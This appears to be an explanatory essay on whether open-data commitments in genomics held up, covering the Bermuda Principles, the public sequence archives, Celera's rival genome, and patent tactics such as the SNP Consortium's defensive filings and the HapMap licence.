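# How open-data commitments in genomics and other sciences held up over time

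## What an open-data commitment is and how to tell whether it held

An open-data commitment is a public promise or rule that the holders of certain data will release them for others to use, at a stated time and on stated terms. Research funders, laboratories, databases and governments have made such commitments in many fields since the 1990s. The best known are the Bermuda Principles of 1996, in which the laboratories of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, agreed to put new sequences online within about a day. Other commitments cover virus samples, patients' genomes, satellite images and AI models.

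Judging whether an open-data commitment held takes some care, because the word "open" can stay on a database's front page for years while the data are released later, fewer people qualify for access, or the useful parts are left out.

### A DNA sequence as data

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, which scientists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Sequencing DNA means finding the order of those letters, which is stored as a text file. A laboratory can read the roughly six billion letters of a person's genome in about a day for about $1,000, according to *DNA Sequencing*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

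Most sequencing machines produce many overlapping fragments of a genome, called reads, which software assembles into longer stretches. Biologists then annotate the result, marking where the genes lie. The data also need metadata, which describe what organism the sample came from, where and when it was collected, and how the laboratory processed it. *The INSDC specifications* (Kodama, O'Cathail et al., 2026) distinguishes ten types of record, including raw reads, samples, annotations and assembled genomes. A promise to release "the sequence" may cover only one of these, so a laboratory can keep its promise and still withhold much of what others need.

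Copying such a file costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall it once strangers have downloaded it.

### What a public repository does

A public repository is an archive that accepts data from many laboratories, checks their format, gives each record a permanent identifier and lets others search and download the collection. The main one for DNA is the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), which consists of GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive near Cambridge in England, and the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ).

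*Open Access and Data Sharing of Nucleotide Sequence Data* (Arita, 2021) dates the collaboration to 1982. At the time, staff typed sequences by hand from published papers, and the European and American databases agreed to exchange their entries and copy them onto magnetic tape for anyone who asked. DDBJ joined in 1987. The three archives now exchange new records at regular intervals. A laboratory deposits its data with one of them and receives an accession number that other scientists can cite, and the record appears in all three. The duplication also protects the collection if one site fails.

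In 2002, the INSDC's advisory board promised free and unrestricted access to every record, with no licences or limits on use, and permanent access by accession number even to records that later prove wrong (Brunak, Danchin and colleagues, 2002, *Nucleotide Sequence Database Policies*). Users don't have to give their names. Because of these terms, INSDC does not accept human genomes that need controlled access, meaning release only to applicants whom a committee has approved for a stated purpose.

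The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs GenBank as part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The components that NCBI's *Now Available* (2026) lists for GenBank's October 2026 release add up to about 65 trillion bases, about 5 trillion more than 63 days earlier. The notice's headline total, 60.07 trillion, matches the previous release.

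### Why laboratories keep data by default

Scientists traditionally released their data when they published a paper on it, or shortly afterwards. David Haussler, who helped assemble the first human genome, said that before the Human Genome Project a successful investigator "held onto their own data as long as they could" (Powell, 2021, *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*).

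Scientists delay releasing data for practical reasons. Their careers depend on publication, and a rival who has the same file can analyse it and publish first. Patents are another reason, since an inventor cannot patent what the public already knows. The wait can be long. Scientific American's *When should a scientist's data be liberated for all to see?* cites *Ardipithecus ramidus*, an early human relative whose discoverers formally described it some 15 years after finding it.

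Companies have another reason to withhold data. Cook-Deegan and McGuire (2017), in *Moving beyond Bermuda*, describe genetic-testing firms as being in a prisoners' dilemma, where each party gains by a choice that leaves all of them worse off. Medicine as a whole would benefit if every firm added its results to a shared database, but each firm does better by using the database without contributing.

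Small groups of scientists found ways around the problem long before there were formal rules. Researchers who worked on fruit flies or on the worm *C. elegans* circulated unpublished findings in newsletters such as *The Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Reardon, Ankeny and colleagues (2016) point out in *Bermuda 2.0* that this sharing took place inside managed networks of trust and credit, where members could tell who belonged. Scientists who deposit data in a worldwide database that allows anonymous downloads have no such assurance, so a formal commitment has to provide some of the trust that used to come from knowing each other.

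### Norms, grant conditions, licences, contracts and treaties

Commitments differ in whom they bind, who can change them, and what happens to somebody who breaks them.

A norm is a shared expectation that no authority enforces. It changes when enough people stop following it, or when the community meets and agrees on something else, and people who break it get a bad reputation. A 2003 meeting of genome scientists and funders in Fort Lauderdale produced an example, which *Genomic data sharing* (2025) reprints. The participants asked users of newly released data to respect the producers' interest in publishing first. They also asked producers to accept the risk that some users would "violate normal standards of scientific etiquette", because immediate release was worth it.

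A funder can turn the same expectation into a grant condition, so that a laboratory that refuses to release its data risks losing its funding. The condition binds only grantees, and the funder can change it without their consent, usually by publishing a notice. NIH adopted its Genomic Data Sharing Policy after public comment, then changed the rules for managing and accessing the data from 25 January 2025, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy*. Under NIH's broader policy for scientific data, grantees must share their data by the date of the associated publication or the end of the award period, whichever comes first.

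A licence is the rights owner's permission to use the data in certain ways, and it applies to every copy. The owner can offer the next version on other terms, but people who already hold a copy under one of the common Creative Commons licences keep the permission they had. The owner has to enforce the licence and may have to sue.

Users must accept a contract, usually called an access agreement in this field, before they receive any data. The contract binds only those who accepted it, so it often forbids users to pass the data on, because anyone they gave a copy to would not be bound by the terms. The data holder normally writes the terms, can revise them, and can, without going to court, cut off a user who breaks them. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, uses this kind of contract.

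Treaties bind governments, which must then pass laws or rules that apply to laboratories. Changing a treaty takes negotiation among the member states, and a state can decline to join, as the United States has with the Convention on Biological Diversity, which 150 countries signed in 1992. Under a protocol to the convention, in force since 2014, researchers must get a country's consent and agree terms with the provider before using its biological material. The aim is benefit sharing, which means that those who supply samples or sequences should receive part of what others make from them. The convention's members discussed sequence data at their 2018 conference.

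The INSDC's promise fits none of these types exactly. It is a rule that the archives set for themselves, on top of what Kodama and colleagues describe as an informal agreement, which the three founders put into a signed arrangement only in 2023. A committee of the members sets the INSDC's direction. Each archive also has its own terms of use, and DDBJ has revised its terms on benefit sharing. Users accept no conditions on what they do with the records, but they also have no agreement they could enforce if the archives changed their policy.

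### Knowledge latency and rights latency

In *Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons* (2010), the legal scholar Jorge Contreras distinguishes two delays that can be used to compare commitments. Knowledge latency is the time between producing data and making them available to others. Rights latency is the time between the data becoming available and others being free to use them without restriction.

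Suppose a laboratory finishes sequencing a soil bacterium on 1 January and uploads the genome on 31 January. The terms of use let anyone download and study it, but only the laboratory may publish on it for the first 12 months. Knowledge latency is 30 days and rights latency is 12 months, so unrestricted use begins about 13 months after the laboratory finished.

Suppose a second laboratory finishes a similar genome on the same day, keeps it until its paper appears 18 months later, and then releases everything without conditions. Its knowledge latency is 18 months and its rights latency is zero. If the first laboratory's rule had run for 18 months, its genome would have become free to use a month later than the second laboratory's, even though other scientists could have been working with it for 17 months before the second genome appeared. A single figure for "time until open" would rank the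 two in the wrong order for anyone who needed to read the data quickly.

Rule-makers have adjusted both delays. In US-funded human genome research, the permitted knowledge latency fell from 12–18 months to six months in 1992 and 24 hours in 1996, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Science article has implications for all rapidly developing fields*. In 2007 NIH kept quick release for one large class of studies but barred users from publishing on the data for up to 12 months. This lengthened only the rights latency and restored some of the data producers' head start.

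The word "embargo" can refer to either kind of delay. A publication embargo, like the one in the example, lengthens rights latency. Data librarians also use the word for a period when a repository keeps files locked, which lengthens knowledge latency. UCSB Library (2026) warns researchers not to rely on such a lock for long-term access control, because it lifts automatically.

Rights latency can also outlast any restriction the repository imposes. NCBI places no restrictions on GenBank data, but it cautions in *About GenBank* that some submitters may claim patents or copyright in what they deposited, and that it cannot judge those claims. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a company may be unable to safely build a product on a sequence that anyone can download today.

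### Five tests of erosion

Any test starts with who made the original promise, what data it covered, and on what schedule and terms. The data can then become less open in five ways while still being called open.

1. Longer delay. Data reach the public later than promised, or restrictions on their use last longer. Both latencies count here. Archives usually date each deposit, so outsiders can often check.
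2. Fewer eligible users. Access that began with anybody, unnamed, narrows to registered users, then perhaps to approved researchers at certain institutions or in certain countries. At the far end stand archives such as dbGaP, the NIH database of human genetic and health data. In NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026), anyone can read a summary of each study, but a researcher must request access to see data on individuals.
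3. Narrower permitted uses. The same people can still get in, but they may do less with what they find. They may lose the right to redistribute the data, for instance, or to use them commercially. Arita borrows two terms from the debate over journals: "gratis" access costs nothing, while "libre" access also carries the freedom to reuse.
4. Less complete content. The records remain but lack things that made them useful. A virus sequence without a date and place of collection is of little help in tracing an outbreak. Some losses are housekeeping. GenBank has stopped collecting quality scores, which estimate how reliable each letter is, with new submissions, and planned to discontinue the files that hold them in October 2026. The INSDC has moved the other way on sample descriptions, with minimum requirements that every new record must meet.
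5. Loss of the archive. The database closes, or stops taking new deposits while the old ones age. Records that exist in only one place are the most exposed.

A change that fails a test isn't necessarily wrong, since research participants may be better off when fewer strangers can read their genomes. Passing a test is weak evidence that a commitment held if nobody monitored compliance. Cook-Deegan and McGuire judge that the Bermuda Principles held, but add that nobody could monitor compliance closely and that enforcement was never complete.

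### The dispute over the word "open"

People disagree about whether open data must be available for anonymous, unconditional download. The UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* describes a January 2021 letter in which a group of scientists urged colleagues to post coronavirus genomes in the INSDC databases, which put no limits on redistribution. Defenders of conditional access reply that laboratories, especially in poorer countries, deposit more data when a database identifies its users and requires them to credit the source. They still consider access open if it is free to everyone who identifies themselves and accepts the terms.

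Arita, who heads DDBJ and so has a stake in the answer, sees a trade-off between how fast data accumulate and how freely people can reuse them, and does not claim to know which matters more for science. Reardon and colleagues call the idea of sharing "value-heavy, but conceptually thin", meaning that almost everyone endorses it but few specify who must hand over what, to whom and when.

The five tests do not depend on settling this, because they measure change from the original terms. A login requirement is not erosion if the database has had it since its first day, but adding one to a database that began with anonymous download is, because fewer people are then eligible to use the data than the original terms allowed.

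### Four recurring pressures

Rule-makers in genomics foresaw commercial rivalry better than any other pressure. It includes competition between firms, patent claims, and fear in sample-supplying countries that companies elsewhere will take the profit. The rule-makers also considered privacy, but it has become harder to protect. Cook-Deegan and McGuire note that the planners of the Human Genome Project assumed they could remove the link between a sequence and a person, and that removing it completely is no longer possible.

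Security concerns arise mostly with pathogens. The sequence of a dangerous virus helps vaccine designers, but it could also help someone recreate the virus. Biologists use the term "dual-use research" for work done for good purposes whose results others could use to cause serious harm.

Cost is the least dramatic of the four, but it never goes away. Arita puts the running cost of DDBJ at $10 million a year, and the American, European and Japanese governments have paid for the three archives for more than 30 years. New databases need funding too, and Rigden and Fernández (2025) count 84 of them in a single annual survey, *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue*.

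*Bermuda's Legacy* (Contreras, 2010) lists five aims that shaped the rules for sharing genome data: coordinating the project, advancing science, limiting patents, protecting the people whose DNA the data describe, and preserving the producers' chance to publish first. The list does not include security or the cost of upkeep.

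## Daily release as a condition of funding in the Human Genome Project

Researchers who studied a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, began the practice of posting new DNA sequences every day. Sydney Brenner chose the worm for his research in 1965, at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, because it grew fast and was easy to handle. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice from that laboratory to the Human Genome Project, using meeting transcripts, letters, grant applications and interviews with participants.

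### From the worm to the human genome

Worm projects took years, and the Cambridge laboratory's funders seldom demanded quick papers, so researchers kept up with one another through visits and newsletters. In 1983 John Sulston, one of Brenner's colleagues, began a physical map of the worm's genome, which shows where copied fragments of DNA lie along the chromosomes. One laboratory could order the fragments, but to place genes on the map it needed help from the many laboratories that studied them. Sulston therefore sent out the map unfinished. At first he used magnetic tape and often had to wait a month or more to share new results. Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis became his partner. Nobody expected to make money from worm genes, so neither man gave up much by sharing.

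James Watson, who then ran the genome office at NIH, saw the worm researchers' nearly complete map taped to a wall at a meeting in 1989. He decided the human project should copy their methods, including how they shared data.

Daily release had to wait for better software. Software assembles reads into longer stretches called contigs, which still contain gaps and errors that staff correct by hand in a stage called finishing. Until 1993 Sulston and Waterston released only finished sequence because they did not want colleagues to build on unreliable drafts. Two new programs then made the drafts much better, and in late 1994 the pair began to post unfinished contigs as well. They used their own laboratories' websites because the public databases did not yet accept unfinished sequence. Sulston wrote to Waterston that an absolute rule of immediate release would be a key step in winning other scientists'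 trust.

Human geneticists had less reason to trust each other, because several teams would race to find the gene behind a disease such as cystic fibrosis, and the losers could have little to show for years of work. NIH and the US Department of Energy, which jointly ran the American part of the project, set the six-month limit in 1992. Jane Peterson, who managed sequencing grants at NIH, called that rule "almost impossible to police" in a 2011 interview (archived under the title of its Duke University consent form, *Informed consent*). Craig Venter, a sequencing scientist who often disagreed with NIH, told Maxson, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2012) that nobody enforced the rule because it was never clear when the six months began. Daily release removes that ambiguity, since an outsider can check the website for the previous day's sequence.

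### What the participants agreed in February 1996

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for the meeting and chose Bermuda as neutral ground. About 50 scientists and officials from the US, Britain, Germany, France and Japan met there from 25 to 28 February 1996. They met mainly to divide up the sequencing, because 99% of the human genome remained unsequenced and laboratories were already duplicating each other's work. In a joint interview filed under Duke University's *Informed consent*, Waterston recalled that his centre and André Rosenthal's group in Germany had sequenced the same piece of DNA.

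Peterson said that NIH staff arrived with no warning that anyone would propose daily release. Richard Durbin, who worked with Sulston at the Sanger Centre, told Maxson (2012) that he had known in advance that it would come up. In the last session, Sulston wrote a draft on a whiteboard while Waterston led the discussion. The terms applied to all human sequence from large centres funded for the public good, and they treated unfinished and finished sequence differently.

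| | Unfinished sequence | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Contigs longer than 1,000 bases (2,000 from 1997) | Corrected and annotated sequence; from 1997, at most one error in 10,000 bases |
| How soon | As soon as possible, "preferably daily" on the whiteboard | Immediately |
| Where | The laboratory's own website; GenBank also took it from 1997–98 | GenBank and its European and Japanese partners |

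The 1,000-base threshold came from the worm project, where Sulston and Waterston thought this was the shortest contig likely to be accurate. Mark Guyer, Peterson's colleague at NIH, recalled that the participants bargained the minimum down until they were close to releasing single reads, then decided that some assembly was necessary.

The Human Genome Organisation, a scientists' association, published the agreed text, under which laboratories should release contigs as soon as possible, and "in some centres" this would happen automatically each day. Later accounts usually give a stricter rule, "within 24 hours".

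Accounts of the patent terms differ too. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* describes a pledge not to seek patents. The published text has no clause on patents, only a statement that the sequence should be freely available in the public domain to encourage research and development and maximise the benefit to society. Francis Collins, who directed the NIH genome centre, went further in his handwritten notes, recording that the group considered a sequence unsuitable for a patent when nobody yet knew what it did. Guyer wrote in a memo the same year that the producers were not to patent the raw sequence they generated. People who worked out what a gene did could still patent the result, and some participants said they hoped others would.

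Several participants thought the rule was bad science. One said in the meeting that colleagues were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everybody would see the previous fortnight's mistakes. Maynard Olson, a leading genome mapper in Seattle who stayed away from Bermuda, favoured open data but said that a laboratory needs more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly. He complained to Waterston that the meeting had turned a technical question into a moral one. Venter and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* that researchers should be wary of releasing or using unreviewed data. Sulston answered such worries by calling the daily files a prerelease, which people could ignore. Durbin told Maxson more bluntly that protecting careless users from confusion was no reason to keep useful data from competent ones.

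The interviews date from 2011 and 2012, some fifteen years after the meeting, and they conflict. Durbin clearly remembered Venter agreeing to the principles, while Guyer remembered him arguing against them and Venter said he barely remembered going. Durbin also counted Olson among the supporters. Maxson Jones and colleagues later used the meeting's transcript, which is a better record of what people said in the room but doesn't cover what they had arranged in the bar.

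### How a show of hands became a rule

The vote was not binding. The participants raised their hands as individuals, many had to consult their governments, and Collins later said he was not sure that even he had authority to decide.

The Wellcome Trust made the agreed principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. NIH added a summarised version to its pilot sequencing grants on 9 April of that year, telling grantees to release data "as rapidly as possible". The two funders paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so a centre that refused their terms had few other sources of money. NIH's pilot awards ran for two years, with a third year that depended on performance, so a centre that withheld its data would soon have to ask the same officials for more money.

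The centres also checked one another. A public web index listed which region of the genome each laboratory meant to sequence. From 1997 a centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released in the previous year, so holding back sequence reduced what it could claim next. At the 1997 and 1998 meetings, participants compared what each centre had promised with what it had delivered. Centres also agreed to exchange raw data so that others could reassemble it and look for errors. Elbert Branscomb, who led the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, described the system as "punishment by public humiliation", and Waterston said that sequence that "wasn't out there" did not count towards the human genome.

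Peterson said that getting 14 or 15 centres to predict their output accurately and release all of it was a continual headache, and that the problem eased once there were fewer centres. In 1999 the project concentrated its work in five centres, four American and one British.

Venter's own laboratory provides a rough test of whether the grant condition changed behaviour. The Institute for Genomic Research in Maryland, which he ran until 1998, took money from several NIH institutes and the Department of Energy. He told Maxson and colleagues that only the human sequencing grant, which Adams held, required nightly release. Adams's team complied, while the institute released its other genomes when Venter's staff had analysed them and published a paper. This comparison rests on Venter's account, and Collins remembered Adams being slow to deliver some of the promised sequence. Still, the funding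 terms are the obvious reason for the difference, since both practices occurred under the same unwilling director.

Even the committed laboratories fell short of the daily standard. A month before the Bermuda meeting, the Sanger Centre was posting its sequence weekly, while St. Louis posted nightly. In 1997 some centres were releasing data as rarely as once a quarter, for technical reasons, and similar trouble continued into 1998. Durbin told Maxson that people did not keep strictly to the nightly rule and paid it "lip service". Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was usually an aspiration, and that the lasting achievement was release well before publication. In most centres the delay before release fell from as much as six months to between a day and three months, a large improvement that still missed the daily standard for which the principles are famous.

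### The limits that patent law set

NIH could require grantees to release data, but the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 limited its power to stop them from patenting. The act gave universities, other non-profit bodies and small businesses the first right to patent inventions they made with federal money. NIH could have sought an exemption by declaring exceptional circumstances, but it never did. In its April 1996 policy, NIH instead acknowledged grantees' rights, warned that raw sequence was inappropriate material for a patent, and said it would monitor whether anyone tried to patent large blocks of sequence.

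Daily release had some of the effect of a ban on patents, because a sequence on a public website no longer counts as new. Patenting was a real concern in 1996 because NIH itself had filed in 1991 for patents on hundreds of gene fragments of unknown function that Venter and Adams had sequenced. The patent office rejected the first applications in 1992, NIH later abandoned them, and several companies began filing their own.

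Merck, the American drug company, had made rapid release a condition of funding before the Bermuda Principles. It feared that patents on half-understood gene fragments would block drug development, so from 1994 it paid for Waterston's group to sequence such fragments. The group agreed by contract to put them in GenBank within 48 hours, and had released about 163,000 by August 1995.

Outside the United States, daily release threatened a wider range of patents. American law let inventors file for a patent up to a year after publication, but many other countries had no such grace period, so a European scientist who posted a sequence could lose the right to patent even a well-understood gene the next day. Governments in Germany, France and Japan, which had told their scientists to produce commercial results, objected to daily release.

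### Germany, Japan and France

Germany's research ministry had invited eight drug and chemical companies into an association that paid for a patenting and licensing agency. In return, the companies got three months of privileged access to the German project's sequences before public release. The scientists who produced a sequence could first ask to keep it confidential for up to six months. The ministry considered this arrangement consistent with normal practice in genetics.

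The foreign funders objected to the restrictions. In March 1997, shortly after the second Bermuda meeting, Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, Aristides Patrinos, wrote that if the restrictions continued, Germany would by definition not be taking part in the Human Genome Project. Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish at once. Guyer said that, as far as he remembered, the other countries were ready to go on without Germany. The ministry suspended the companies' privilege that month and formally ended it for the sequencing consortium by early 1998, but kept it for its other genome laboratories until 2004. In 2013 the ministry reported that it could not trace any patents to the arrangement.

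In Japan, the agency that paid for sequencing gave laboratories three months to hand in finished sequence, then held it for about three more, officially to check its quality. Foreign scientists suspected that the agency was looking for genes to patent. In March 1998, Collins, Patrinos and the Wellcome Trust's Michael Morgan complained in a stern letter that only one of four Japanese groups was releasing its drafts quickly. Japan never adopted a written policy on daily release. Yoshiyuki Sakaki, whose group already followed the principles, took charge of a new programme that October under what he called a "non-written agreement". Two of the other groups finished their grants under the old rules.

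France's national sequencing centre, Genoscope, released the human sequence it produced in-house every day, but its director could not promise the same for projects shared with other French laboratories. He said it was easier to follow the rules than to get a formal policy. China joined in 1999 on condition that it followed the daily-release rules.

By 1998, the major funders had all allowed daily release, but only NIH's genome institute and the Wellcome Trust had made it explicit policy across their human sequencing. The Department of Energy complied without a formal statement. Elsewhere, officials ignored an existing rule or made an exception for the few laboratories that sequenced human DNA. Making exceptions was faster than changing the law and left the commercial policy in force for everyone else.

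### Celera's business model

In May 1998 Venter announced that he would sequence the human genome faster and far more cheaply than the public project. He would do it through a new company, later named Celera Genomics, with backing from the maker of the newest sequencing machines. The public centres first put large pieces of DNA in order along the chromosomes, then sequenced each piece. Celera would instead break up the entire genome, sequence the fragments and use a computer to work out how they fitted together. Venter had shown in 1995 that this method worked for a bacterium, but the public project's leaders had rejected it for humans because they expected gaps and errors.

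Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent a limited number of genes that it had studied in detail. Venter told Maxson and colleagues that he had to justify spending $300 million, and that drug companies paid tens of millions of dollars for access, mainly because Celera could offer the mouse genome to compare with the human one. He promised to release the human sequence publicly every three months.

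Some observers called for an end to federal funding of the public project. At a congressional hearing that June, Collins described Celera's plan for quarterly release as commendable but weaker than the international standard of 24 hours. He also said the company's promise was not binding, since managers could leave or shareholders could decide to stop giving the data away. Celera never made the quarterly releases. This may be partly because its method assembled the genome all at once, and so did not produce finished pieces along the way as the public centres' method did.

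The public centres kept posting their data, and Celera downloaded it and combined it with its own sequence to build its version of the genome. Scientists on the two sides argued for years about how much Celera's result depended on the public data. Celera had broken no rule, since the Bermuda Principles placed the sequence in the public domain, where commercial rivals could also use it, but the public project could not use Celera's data in the same way.

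The two sides agreed to a tie, which Patrinos negotiated, and announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000.

### The exception that *Science* made

Journals had come to expect authors to deposit a sequence in a public database when they published on it, and by 1992 at least 36 required it. *Science*, however, agreed to publish Celera's genome in February 2001 without a GenBank deposit. The company kept the data on its own website, where academic and non-profit researchers were to have free access and could patent their discoveries without owing Celera anything.

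Maxson Jones and colleagues report that most users needed an expensive subscription to get more than a million of the genome's roughly three billion bases. Free access was enough for a researcher interested in one gene, but not for one who wanted to compare whole chromosomes.

Scientists protested Celera's terms before its paper appeared. Michael Ashburner, a fruit-fly geneticist at Cambridge, attacked them in an open letter in December 2000. The public project sent its own paper to *Nature*, which published it the same week as Celera's. Critics objected that other scientists could not freely combine Celera's sequence with the rest of GenBank, and that other companies would ask for the same treatment.

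Celera gave up its subscription business in 2005 and deposited its human, mouse and rat sequences in the public archive. By then the public project had published its finished human genome, and customers had little reason to pay for a rival draft. Celera's patent holdings were also smaller than its opponents had feared. Venter received 15 patents on DNA from human genome sequencing, most of them from his time at the Institute for Genomic Research.

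### How much of the outcome daily release explains

*The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes the project as a race to keep the genome from being privatised. But the daily-release rule is two years older than Celera, so the company cannot have been the reason for it. Maxson Jones and Cook-Deegan (2021), in *Complicated legacies*, call the principles a touchstone for open science. The public project finished two years before its original target of 2005, and almost all research now uses its sequence, but this does not show that daily release made it succeed.

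Money and organisation explain much of the project's speed. The Wellcome Trust raised its commitment soon after Celera's announcement. The project then cut its sequencing to five centres, bought the same new machines as Celera, and prioritised a rough draft over a finished sequence. It could have done all of this while releasing data monthly instead of daily. NIH and the Wellcome Trust could also have sequenced the whole genome without their foreign partners, so their threat to exclude Germany was believable.

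Leadership mattered most at the start. Sulston and Waterston ran the two largest sequencing centres in the world and already followed the rule they proposed. They had also won over Collins, who had been hunting disease genes himself and was "taken aback" when Sulston first insisted on immediate release as a condition of working together. Peterson said that the rule would have been much harder to establish if only NIH had wanted it. Venter was more critical. He told Maxson and colleagues that the Wellcome Trust and NIH had come to Bermuda with a plan and presented it to everybody else, and that Morgan had said the Trust did not trust its own scientists to release data promptly. The NIH staff's surprise is evidence against a joint plan, but not against one prepared by the Trust's side.

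Celera's arrival raised the standing of daily release. The rule had divided the scientists in 1996, but two years later it was their simplest way to explain to Congress why taxpayers should fund a genome that a company was offering to produce. Waterston doubted that the principles would have had the same impact without Celera. Maxson Jones and colleagues go further and say that the contest made daily release seem more necessary than it was. Even if Venter had kept his promise of quarterly release, they point out, the public project could have released its data sooner than Celera without posting every night. Other genome projects had worked with slower schedules. The mouse and human mapping groups had just moved from 90 days to 30, and the project on *Arabidopsis*, a small plant, used three months.

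The case for releasing data before publication is stronger than the case for releasing it daily. Early release let the centres see which regions others had covered, and it let outsiders use the sequence years before the papers. Tom Maniatis at Harvard checked the new data nightly for genes active in nerve cells. Guyer recalled Sulston also making a political argument in Bermuda, that a few laboratories were about to receive so much money that others would resent them, and that releasing everything would protect them from accusations of hoarding. Durbin considers the rule a very good solution for this project, but he thinks the public sequence also prevailed because its databases and genome browsers made it easy to use and because nobody held patents or other rights that restricted it. The economist Heidi Williams later found that genes sequenced by the public project had 20–30% more scientific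 citations than genes under Celera's restrictions.

There is little evidence that daily release succeeded in preventing patents. The public centres seem to have avoided patenting raw sequence, but some of them patented genes. Venter said that drug companies downloaded the public data every night, searched it and filed patents on what they found, and that their executives laughed about it. He was in a dispute with the project and gave no figures. Olson, who had no company to defend, also thought the project was badly designed for blocking patents, because it sequenced chromosomes from end to end instead of starting with the genes.

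In March 2000 President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair issued a statement supporting rapid release of raw human sequence data. Traders misread it as an attack on all gene patents, and the Nasdaq biotechnology index suffered what was then its second-largest daily loss.

The rule also made it possible for others to publish a laboratory's early data before the laboratory did. Durbin recalled cases of this and said they made others wary. Some centres posted notices on their websites asking users not to publish analyses before they did, which restored part of the delay in free use of the data that the principles had removed. The funders addressed that conflict at Fort Lauderdale in 2003.

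Guyer stressed that the Bermuda policy covered large-scale sequencing and was never meant for ordinary investigators' grants. Peterson wanted rapid release to spread further, and in 2011 she worried that it might be "a bubble that goes away" once the people who had fought for it retired. She said many laboratories were not releasing their data even when they published. Durbin had seen scientists release data early for a time and then stop, sometimes because a colleague had talked them out of it.

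## Patents, licences and private databases built on public genome data

Daily release made it harder to patent a bare sequence, but a company could still add its own findings to the sequence and claim the combination. Patent examiners refuse claims that are old or obvious in light of the prior art, meaning everything already public on the relevant date. In The Scientist's *Staking claims*, Q. Todd Dickinson, a former head of the US patent office, said one reason for the fast release of the mouse genome was that daily deposits established a date of first disclosure.

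Publishing a DNA sequence gives much weaker protection against patents that cover more than the sequence itself. Suppose a public database lists three places near a liver gene where people's DNA varies. A company uses its own patient records to find that people with one combination of variants at these places react badly to a drug, and under the law of the 1990s it patents a test for that combination. Anyone can still download the variants, but a hospital needs the company's permission to use them to test patients before prescribing the drug.

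A company could also keep its evidence private instead of seeking a patent. Celera did something similar when it merged the public sequence with its own and sold access to the result. European law has given database makers an extra right against copying since 1996, but in *New Paradigms in Industry*, Morgan of the Wellcome Trust told an American audience that this right had made no difference to academic biologists. Contracts and secrecy mattered more than the database right.

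### A drug company pays for public data

The drug company Merck set up the Merck Gene Index, its deal with Waterston's group to publish gene fragments, in response to a private database. In July 1994 Human Genome Sciences, a Maryland company, agreed with Craig Venter's institute and the drug company SmithKline Beecham to build a collection of human genes, according to BioCentury's *Human Genome Sciences other research news* (1994). By October, BioCentury reported, the company had partial or complete sequences for 30,000 to 35,000 genes. Academic scientists who wanted full access had to give Human Genome Sciences a first option on commercial rights to what they found.

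Merck planned to process 300,000 sequences in 18 months, Charles Craig reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld. By 1996, BioWorld expected the total to pass 400,000 within two years. Merck got the data at the same time as its competitors. Jeff Sturchio, its director of science policy, said the company regarded sequences as a research tool. Merck earned its money from finished drugs, so it lost little if every rival had the same list of genes.

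The Merck Gene Index made gene fragments public, as Merck intended, but a published fragment is poor prior art against a patent on a whole gene. In 1995 Human Genome Sciences applied for a patent on the complete gene for a protein called CCR5. The next year, academic groups discovered that HIV uses this protein to enter cells, which the company hadn't known when it filed. The patent office still granted the patent in 2000.

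In 2001 the US Patent and Trademark Office raised its standard, requiring applicants to make a credible claim that the gene had a specific and substantial use, according to a filing in *Association For Molecular Pathology v. United States Patent and Trademark Office* on Justia. This ruled out patents on all gene fragments that nobody understood, whereas Merck could only block such patents by publishing one sequence after another.

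### Filing patents in order to abandon them

By the late 1990s companies were also collecting single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, which are places in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. Researchers use them as landmarks when they look for genes that affect disease or the response to a drug. In April 1999 ten drug companies joined the Wellcome Trust in the SNP Consortium to find SNPs and make them freely available. Russo's *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* reports that the Trust contributed $14 million of an estimated $45 million to attract the companies, and that the target was 300,000 SNPs. In February 2001 the consortium and the public sequencing centres published a map of 1.42 million.

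The consortium filed patent applications on its SNPs although it never intended to own them. At the time, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had published it first. A rival could see the consortium's published data, file within a year of publication, and use laboratory notebooks to show that it had found the same SNP earlier. A patent application gave the consortium an official date of its own and the standing to dispute the rival's. After publishing the SNPs, the consortium abandoned the applications or converted them into statutory invention registrations, which counted as prior art from their filing dates but gave their owner no power to stop others from using the invention.

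The method delayed the data's release and required legal fees. The consortium held back each SNP until it knew the SNP's position in the genome, so that rivals couldn't use an early list to file first, and then released the SNPs in batches. Users got the data later than the Bermuda Principles allowed, but with few patent claims attached. The method also suited rich companies with patent departments better than a university laboratory. The main reason for using it disappeared in 2013, when the United States began to award patents to the first inventor to file and abolished the registrations.

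### The HapMap licence

The International HapMap Project began in October 2002 to map haplotypes, which are blocks of neighbouring SNPs that tend to be inherited together. Researchers can test a few well-chosen "tag" SNPs in a block and infer the rest. The project used DNA from 270 people in China, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Its laboratories produced genotypes, which record the letters each person carries at each SNP, and computers then had to work out the haplotypes from them. The consortium worried that a company would combine these genotypes with a few of its own, work out the haplotypes first and patent them. Such patents, which some scientists called parasitic, could have stopped other people from using HapMap's own data.

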